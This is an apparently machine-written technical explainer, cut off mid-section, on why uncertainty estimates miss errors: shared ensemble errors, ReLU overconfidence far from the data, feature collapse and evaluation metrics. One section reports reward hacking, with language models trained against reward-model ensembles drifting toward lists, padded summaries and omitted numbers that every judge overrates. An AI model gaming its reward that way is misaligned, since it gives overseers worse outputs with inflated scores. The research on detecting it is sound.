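# Failures that uncertainty estimates miss, and how to catch them

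## What an uncertainty estimate is and what it means to miss a case

An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies a machine-learning model's output and should be high when that output is likely to be wrong. People who build these systems use it to decide which outputs to act on and which to check. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for cervical smears that keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office where a machine sorts letters by zip code and a person takes the ones it cannot read reliably.

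The general name for this arrangement is selective prediction, or selective classification when the model picks from a fixed list of classes. The idea was already about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. It protects people only from errors that have high uncertainty estimates. A miss is a wrong output whose estimate is too low to trigger a review, so the system acts on it unchecked. A confident error is slightly different, because it is a wrong output to which the model assigns high confidence, whatever the threshold for review. If that threshold is set high, even an error made with moderate confidence can be a miss.

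### From input to decision

An input $x$ arrives, say a photograph. The trained model $f$ produces an output $f(x)$, and a scoring function produces a number $\kappa(x)$. Most papers work with a confidence score, which is an uncertainty estimate turned upside down, so that high means safe. Someone has fixed a threshold $\theta$ beforehand, and the system compares the two:

$$\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases} \text{accept } f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x)\ge\theta\\ \text{send to review} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

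$\kappa$ does not have to be a probability here. Only its ranking of the cases matters, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that the same holds for language models.

The threshold can come from a target error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv take a sample of cases with known answers, sort them by confidence, and search for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases stays below the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a target of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. It also limits the rate of misses without eliminating them.

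### A worked example

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The 1,000 cases whose uncertainty estimates exceed a threshold go to review, and the model got 400 of these wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Sent to review | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| All cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

By most standards this estimator is good. It catches 400 of the 500 errors, where a random draw of 1,000 cases would catch about 50. However, reviewers also have to read 600 correct outputs. The 100 errors among the accepted cases are the misses. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls them "silent" failures.

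We can turn those 100 misses into a rate in two ways. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, 100 out of 9,000 or 1.1%, which is what a patient would want to know once the system has accepted the reading of her smear. Traub and colleagues add generalized risk, the chance that any case arriving at the system ends as a miss, which is 100 out of 10,000 or 1.0%. The two rates are close when coverage, the share of cases that the system accepts, is high, as it is here at 90%. They differ more as coverage falls. If the system accepted only 2,000 cases and 100 of them were wrong, selective risk would be 5% and generalized risk would still be 1%.

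The table also shows how to judge a second detector. Reviewers already have 1,000 of the cases, so only its results on the other 9,000 matter. A detector could flag 400 of the 500 errors when tested alone and still remove no misses, if those are the 400 errors reviewers already have. With the same score, it would remove all 100 misses if the 400 errors it flagged included them.

### Where the number comes from

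The score that takes the least computation is one that a classifier already produces. The classifier's last layer gives a raw number for each class, the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the largest is used as the confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as the baseline for other methods to beat, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats it as the standard for image classifiers.

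Gal and Ghahramani argued that a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. Their alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. They keep dropout on after training, run the same input through the network many times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate.

Disagreement between the networks in a deep ensemble is a sign of uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights, and average their predicted probabilities. An error that all the networks share produces no disagreement, so disagreement can't be used to detect it.

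Other methods ignore the prediction and measure how far an input lies from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) takes the network's internal description of an image, a list of a few hundred numbers, and computes the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The method typically sets the distance cut-off so that about 95% of familiar data passes, which requires no examples of unfamiliar data. An older variant, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input is from the centre of each class and assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud.

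Language models writing free text have no short list of classes to spread probability over. A common way to estimate their uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, ideally in meaning rather than wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares answers by meaning, using a measure called semantic entropy.

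For image classifiers, more elaborate scores have mostly not beaten the softmax score. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that softmax and Monte Carlo dropout performed nearly identically on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, they accepted the most confident 60% of cases and found a 10% error rate with softmax, against more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on a much broader range of tests, including image corruptions, unseen subtypes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across that range, although averaging the softmax over dropout runs often helped. The comparison did not include deep ensembles.

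### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers often split uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, like the next toss of a fair coin, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. With an ensemble that predicts a quantity, the usual calculation splits the total variance in two:

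$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the members' own variances} + \text{variance of their mean predictions}$$

The first term estimates the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If five networks all predict that a bus will come in 10 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the total variance is 9 and all of it counts as aleatoric. If they predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 0, the total variance is 8 and all of it counts as epistemic.

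Epistemic uncertainty is easier to define than to measure. Jaeger and colleagues expected the measure associated with it to do better on unfamiliar data, but it did not. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete by construction because they leave out systematic error.

### Ranking, calibration and the curve between them

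AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen success. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the 10,000-case example, AUROC is 0.87 if we use the accept-or-review decision as the score and count ties as half. That is "good" on a rough scale from Hendrycks and Gimpel, which they call debatable, but it is compatible with 100 misses.

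A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. A calibrated model can still rank its errors badly. Suppose a model reports 92% confidence on 500 cases and gets 40 wrong, then reports 88% on another 500 and gets 60 wrong. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Sending the less confident half to review would catch 60 of the 100 errors, while reviewing a random half would catch about 50.

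A model can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overestimates the risk of disease for all of them. It also cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of ranking but only 36% with a measure of calibration. Even without a consistent overestimate, a single confidence value can mislead. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting its own errors, yet its average confidence on wrong answers was 80%. Most right answers scored even higher, so 80% was a low score for this network, although it sounds safe.

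Rounding can also make ranking fail. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the usual 32-bit precision, many high softmax values round to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident outputs. For one accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit.

AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a classifier makes, so a method can score higher by making the classifier worse if the added errors are easy to spot. ConfidNet, a network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class, beat Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and it did better when Jaeger and colleagues measured accuracy and error detection together.

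The risk-coverage curve measures both. To draw it, we sort the cases by confidence, accept only the top few, and record the error rate among them, then repeat this with more cases until all are accepted. In the 10,000-case example, the risk is 1.1% at 90% coverage and 5% at full coverage. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 95% coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric, but two years later Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, argued for replacing it. AURC averages selective risk, so an error among the first ten accepted cases counts as a 10% risk at that point and weighs far more than one further down. Averaging generalized risk avoids this, and it substantially changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of six datasets. Some claims that one estimator beats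 another therefore depend on which risk is averaged.

### Wrong, unfamiliar, costly

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three different questions as one: whether an output is wrong, whether the input is unfamiliar, and whether an error would have serious consequences.

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the answer is wrong are separate questions. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it is shown an ape of a breed that was absent from the training data, the input is unfamiliar, but the answer "ape" may well be right. The classifier can also get an ordinary bear photograph wrong. Researchers call an input from a different distribution than the training data out-of-distribution, and much of the work on detecting such inputs is presented as a way to catch failures but tests only for unfamiliarity. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for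 Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests three scores from that literature on the errors of video classifiers. Plain softmax probability clearly beat two of them on three of four datasets. The third, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, stayed close to softmax throughout, and on the fourth dataset all four scores were about equally poor. Shin and Kim likewise report that distance-based scores predict failure less well than softmax when used alone. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, however, distance-based methods did best when the input was of an entirely different kind from the training data, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier.

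None of these scores includes cost. If a review costs $r$, an uncaught error costs $L$, and the reviewer is always right, then review is worthwhile whenever the probability of error exceeds $r/L$. If an error costs twenty times as much as a review, this rule justifies checking every case with more than a 5% chance of error. If it costs a thousand times as much, the threshold drops to 0.1%. The rule needs a calibrated probability, so a score that only ranks cases is not enough. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) builds a rule of this type for language models, combining a confidence estimate with the value of a correct abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to fix a target error rate because meaningful costs are often hard to state, and they give the example of an autopilot that disengages. Their doubt is reasonable, but a target error rate doesn't account for the cost of each error, since a selective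 risk is 1.1% whether the 100 misses are misread zip codes or overlooked cancers.

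## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Suppose all five networks in an ensemble assign a photograph to the same wrong class, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. The variance of these probabilities is 0.00004, so the ensemble has almost no uncertainty as measured by disagreement. The correct probability for that class is 0, so the average squared error is about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

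Five other networks assign the wrong class probabilities of 0.97, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.60. Their average squared error is lower than in the first case, at 0.43, but their variance is about 3,000 times as large, at 0.125. A review rule based on disagreement would therefore catch this case and miss the first one.

The formula shows why. If $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the members' predictions and $\bar f$ is their average, then

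$$\text{disagreement}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

The networks' disagreement is calculated without the true answer. If the photograph had shown the class they predicted, the first five networks would have been right, and their disagreement would still have been 0.00004. Adding members doesn't help, because a thousand networks with the same error only give a more precise estimate of the same tiny number. The members' own confidence doesn't reveal the error either, since each of them is at least 96% sure.

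### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to split a model's expected error. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of one trained model, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over all the models that the same training procedure could have produced. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{expected error}}=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\bigl(f(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

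Noise is the aleatoric part, bias is the distance between the average model and the truth, and variance is the scatter of individual models around their average. In the first example, nearly all of the 0.94 is bias. Bias and variance are both epistemic, but the usual ensemble formula for epistemic uncertainty estimates only the variance.

Jiménez and colleagues trace bias to two sources. Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen type can express the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Large neural networks can express almost any function, so they have little of this error. Estimation bias comes from limited data and from regularization, techniques such as weight decay and early stopping that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Regularization is an ordinary part of training, and it makes the trained networks more alike. This lowers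 variance, the part of the error that an ensemble can measure, and raises the bias that it misses.

### A test with a known answer

With real data, nobody knows the true curve, so Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial task in which they did. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and outcomes follow

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,x^4)$$

Below about 0.4, the curve swings up and down rapidly and the data have almost no noise. Above that, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

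A deep ensemble of ten networks, each trained to output a mean and a variance for every input, failed to follow the curve on the left. It estimated high noise there, where there was almost none, and low epistemic uncertainty, even though its predictions were clearly wrong.

The false noise comes from how a network learns its variance output. Training compares the network's predictions with the recorded outcomes, and the gaps contain both real noise and the network's own error. On average, the learned variance is

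$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x)\bigr]=\sigma^2(x)+\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2$$

If the true value is 1.0 with no noise and the network predicts 0.6, it learns a variance of 0.16, and the usual split counts all of that variance as irreducible noise. An engineer who relied on the split would conclude that more data would not help in that region, even though it would. Total uncertainty also rises, so a review rule based on the total is more likely to catch the error than one based on epistemic uncertainty alone. But this works only where the training data exposed the error.

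The second finding concerns the variance itself. Jiménez and colleagues built what they call a reference distribution: they drew 20 fresh datasets from the known process and trained 10 networks on each from different random starting weights, which gave 200 models. Their total variance splits in two:

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{average variance within a dataset}}_{\text{training randomness}}+\underbrace{\text{variance between dataset averages}}_{\text{choice of data}}$$

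All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so the differences between them don't show the variance due to the choice of data. With 100 training points, the ensemble's variance averaged 0.007, against 0.041 for the reference. The two were much closer once the researchers removed the part due to the choice of data. Training each member on its own random resample of the data, known as the bootstrap, gave only 0.006, because resampling a dataset can't supply cases it never contained.

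They repeated the comparison on about 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate subsets with five networks for each. The ensemble's variance for the log-transformed trip duration averaged 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 for the reference, of which 0.0096 came from training randomness. The ensemble underestimated the reference for about 80% of test trips according to the paper's text, although a figure caption implies about 70%. The shortfall is much smaller than in the artificial task, probably because each subset held about 12,000 trips and the choice of subset mattered less.

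The reference distribution measures only variance. On the left side of the artificial task, its 200 models still had a large bias, and this shared error did not show up as disagreement between them, even with 20 independent datasets.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty in safety-critical work. They also recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several methods that capture different parts of the uncertainty. The lower-bound reading fits ensembles well but some other methods badly. In the same experiment, two Bayesian approximations gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, compared with 0.041 for the reference. The researchers attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying function.

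*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes a test that checks part of this with labelled data. The test groups cases on which the members gave similar outputs, finds how often the class was correct, and compares the members' average squared distance from that frequency with their variance. The difference is the squared gap between the true frequency and the average prediction, which is a form of bias. Suppose many cases have outputs like the five in the first example. The ensemble passes if the class is correct in 97% of them. At 60% it fails, because the squared gap is 0.137, thousands of times the reported variance.

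An ensemble that passes this test is still wrong on 3% of those cases. Hoarau proves that when an ensemble passes perfectly, its spread gives no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction, so disagreement among its members can't identify the 3%.

### Why disagreement can shrink as models grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the members of an ensemble disagreed less when the networks were larger. In theory they should disagree more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. The experiments used ensembles of ten simple networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, of many sizes and trained on varying amounts of data. Disagreement was measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is zero when all members agree.

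On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this measure fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10 it was low for large networks trained on little data, where the researchers had expected it to peak. The larger networks were somewhat more accurate, so poor training doesn't explain the drop.

The practical damage varied with network size and the amount of training data. Epistemic uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the unfamiliar images tended to have lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. The same happened for small networks with plenty of data, and the researchers could not explain why. In ensembles of a standard image network trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, uncertainty was about the same for images the ensemble got wrong as for those it got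 right.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation based on how averaging reduces variance. If individual networks' probabilities for some input have a variance of 0.04, the averages of independent groups of four have a variance of 0.01, and the averages of groups of sixteen have a variance of 0.0025. An ensemble whose members are ensembles will therefore show less disagreement between its members as the inner groups grow, even though the networks within each group still disagree.

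Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them into 12 pairs, 8 triples and so on up to two groups of 12. The average prediction of all 24 was the same in every grouping. As the groups grew, disagreement between them fell steadily and slowly became worse at flagging images of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain.

A wide network may do something similar internally. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, so differences between the units may cancel before they reach the output. Kirsch found support for this hypothesis by selecting ten different sub-networks from a single wide MNIST network, which disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. Theory also supports it, since under certain conditions infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights. However, the proof covers only explicit ensembles of ensembles,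 and Kirsch states that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern in wide networks.

Detection can hold up even when disagreement falls. On MNIST, wider networks disagreed less but separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, because the disagreement scores shrank but still ranked the inputs correctly. The risk is that a team that moved to a wider network and kept its old cut-off would send fewer cases to review.

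### Dropout and cheaper ensembles

Training five or ten full networks takes a lot of compute, so many teams use Monte Carlo dropout instead. It trains a single network, then randomly switches off different units for each prediction and uses the variance among the predictions to estimate uncertainty. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested this method on simple curves with a stretch of training data missing from the middle. Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the edges of the data, but the variance from dropout stayed nearly the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the data, while its variance there was the same as elsewhere.

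When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random seeds, uncertainty did rise in the gaps, because the networks diverged where data was scarce. But this takes most of the computation that an ensemble needs. These were tiny networks on toy problems, and the researchers call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Hoarau reports a better result for dropout on CIFAR-10, split into ten yes-or-no tasks. Dropout's variance matched its squared error fairly well compared with other methods, and random forests did worst. The two results are compatible because Hoarau tested on images of the same kind as the training data, while the failure on the toy curves occurred where there was no data.

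BatchEnsemble is cheaper still at prediction time, because all its members run in one pass. They share one weight matrix $W$, and each member rescales its rows and columns with two small vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

Here $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10, a heavily corrupted version of the same images, and images of house numbers. Disagreement in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members make the same prediction.

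| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single model. In a separate test on MNIST, its members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed. The deep ensemble scored best on nearly every measure, but on corrupted images its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

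Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found the opposite on tabular and time-series data, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and beat dropout. They suspect that members stay similar in image networks because these networks reuse weights across a picture, but they note that this can't explain the MNIST result, which came from an ordinary feed-forward network. Network size and training length may also matter, since Zamyatin and colleagues trained a fairly small network for 75 epochs (passes through the data), while the original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and at least 250 epochs.

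Deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble can predict equally well yet give very different epistemic estimates. Blørstad and colleagues trained both on California house prices, leaving out the extreme values of two features, then tested them on data that included those extremes. The two methods had similar errors, but epistemic variance rose by 0.385 for the deep ensemble and by 0.072 for BatchEnsemble, so a variance threshold tuned on one would not work for the other.

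### What ensembles are still good for

Ensembles are still useful because averaging the members' predictions reduces errors on which they differ, although it leaves shared errors in place. The squared error of the averaged prediction is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the amount of their disagreement. In the second example at the start of this section, averaging lowers the error from 0.43 to 0.31, a reduction of 0.125. In the first example, the reduction is 0.00004.

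A larger single model can provide much the same benefit as an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four image networks with one wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10. Both improved on a single small network on much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements on each image. On a newly collected test set, where all the models did worse, the correlation was still 0.76.

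Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement provided a warning that a single model lacks. Disagreement rose on shifted data, but when they compared images with the same average uncertainty across individual members, it was almost the same for familiar and shifted data. Most of the apparent warning was already present in the individual members' confidence. In a related finding, ensembles were about as accurate on shifted data as single models with the same accuracy on familiar data, even when the ensembles mixed different network designs.

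Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it isn't always easy to train one large model that does as well. But they warn against treating disagreement among the members as a trustworthy measure of uncertainty when there are no correct answers to check it against.

### Reward models that agree on a bad answer

Shared errors are a greater problem when another system is optimised against the ensemble's scores. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers and was itself trained on human comparisons. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training pushes the language model towards it, which is usually called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could help, because an answer that one member overrates may get an accurate score from the others, and developers can lower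 the reward when the scores differ.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ensemble of reward models works better when its members come from separately pretrained language models. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. In one task, the reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the chosen summary was better than one from the original system. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not.

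Diversity helped, but several reward hacks remained. After a helpful assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error. Every ensemble member scored these outputs highly, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

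Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by distance from the training data. On answers similar to those people had compared, the members make different errors, so their disagreement is informative. Training moves the language model towards answers on which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An image classifier makes its shared errors only on images that happen to trigger them, whereas this kind of training pushes the language model towards answers that do.

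Later work has confirmed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using several other models as judges. The scores were smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the judges' scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Using judges from different developers may not fix this, because separately built language models also share errors.

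*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the trained model converges to the one that is best under the ensemble's average reward. If the members' errors are independent, they cancel and the average is the true reward. But if the members share a bias, it remains in the average, and the trained model converges to the one that is best under that biased reward.

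Some shared errors are harmless, however. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shift the scores of all answers to a question equally from errors that depend on the answer. The best answer still ranks first if every judge adds a point to every answer. But if the judges add a point only to long answers, a worse but longer answer can rank first, and the judges' scores will still agree.

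## Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar to the network

The reward models that agreed on bad answers were scoring inputs far from their training data. A classifier can also be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data because of the geometry of the network. Its confidence may rise with distance from the data. Its internal representation of the input may leave out whatever makes the input new, or may contain signs that the input is new that the confidence score doesn't use.

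### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. In region $l$, the class scores that go into the softmax are

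$$f(x)=V^l x+a^l$$

where $V^l$ has one row per class.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) asked in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* what happens when we multiply an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. The line can't re-enter a convex region that it has left, so it must eventually stay in one region, where every class score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.

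Their theorem requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r}e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

"Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

A two-class example shows why this happens. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the training data lie between −5 and 5, and in the last region on the right the score of class A exceeds that of class B by $0.5x-1$. The confidence in A is $1/(1+e^{-(0.5x-1)})$. It is 73% at $x=4$, which is within the range of the training data, but rises to 98% at 10 and 99.99% at 20, although no training input is near 20. The gap between the scores grows linearly with $x$, and the softmax turns a large gap into near certainty. If the two scores grew at the same rate, the gap would stay constant, which is why the theorem requires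 the rows to differ.

Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, divides all scores by a constant. This only moves the problem further out. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence at 20 to 98.9%, but the confidence at 40 is still above 99.99%.

The theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units and ordinary pooling. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. So the problem also affects valid images, although the theorem doesn't prove this.

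In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each class score is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every score therefore approaches zero and the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Hein and colleagues prove this too, and conclude that the overconfidence of ReLU networks comes from their architecture.

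Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They increase one feature at a time, such as a measurement in a patient's record, and assume that every class score depends on every feature in the region where each network ends up as that feature grows. Four common estimates then converge to fixed values: the highest softmax probability, the variance between networks, the entropy of their average prediction, and the mutual information, the disagreement measure that Fellaji and Pennerath used.

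As an input moves away from the training data, an ensemble's variance can level off at a high or a low value. Suppose five networks all become certain of their predictions. If they predict the same class, their variance goes to zero and the estimate misses the case. If three predict A and two predict B, the variance for each class stays at 0.24, and a review rule would probably catch the case. Either way, the variance stops responding to distance, so it is no higher for a measurement a hundred times the normal value than for one ten times the normal value.

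On an artificial two-dimensional task, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty outside the data for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble trained to make its members differ had fewer such areas. Uncertainty did vary along the boundaries between classes, where the condition can fail. The proof doesn't cover GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and Ulmer and Cinà leave that case open.

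### Features that a classifier discards

An input can also be new without being extreme. A classifier turns each image into a list of internal features, and training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. If inputs have two coordinates and the two classes differ only in the first, a network can classify them perfectly while ignoring the second. Such a network gives the familiar point (3, 0) and the very unfamiliar point (3, 100) the same features, so no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

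This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clouds of points in a plane, each representing a class. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, placing a marked point from an empty part of the plane on top of one of the classes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the same effect with photographs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because a network can separate cats from airplanes and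 trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs. The network can only label a dog as an airplane, cat or truck, so every dog the system accepts is an undetected error.

Softmax confidence has the same weakness, because the network computes it from the same features. In another test by Li and colleagues, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. They also tested 14 larger networks that sort images into ImageNet's thousand classes, on three collections of images from outside those classes. When they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

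A stricter threshold would stop more of them, but it would also stop many ordinary photographs. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects and have more than one correct label, so the network's uncertainty about them is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with images of new classes, softmax-type scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. These scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits best, which can be as high for a photograph of a cluttered desk as for one of an unfamiliar animal.

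To estimate how well any detector could do with a given network's features, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle. This is a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, is trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They tested it on held-out images of both kinds and counted any shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as irreducible error. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. The bound is approximate, because a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear classifier confuses, though a real detector would have to find that boundary without training on the unfamiliar images.

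Ordinary detectors fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that didn't help distinguish the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions of variation that worked best for a given comparison, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one collection of images made detection worse on others.

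### What a single confidence score leaves out

Sometimes the features do contain a warning, but the confidence score doesn't depend on it. Shin and Kim start from a local argument about ViT-B/16, an image network whose last layer of features has 768 numbers. If a small step $\delta$ changes the features $\phi$, the confidence $s$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta s\approx \nabla_\phi s\cdot\delta$$

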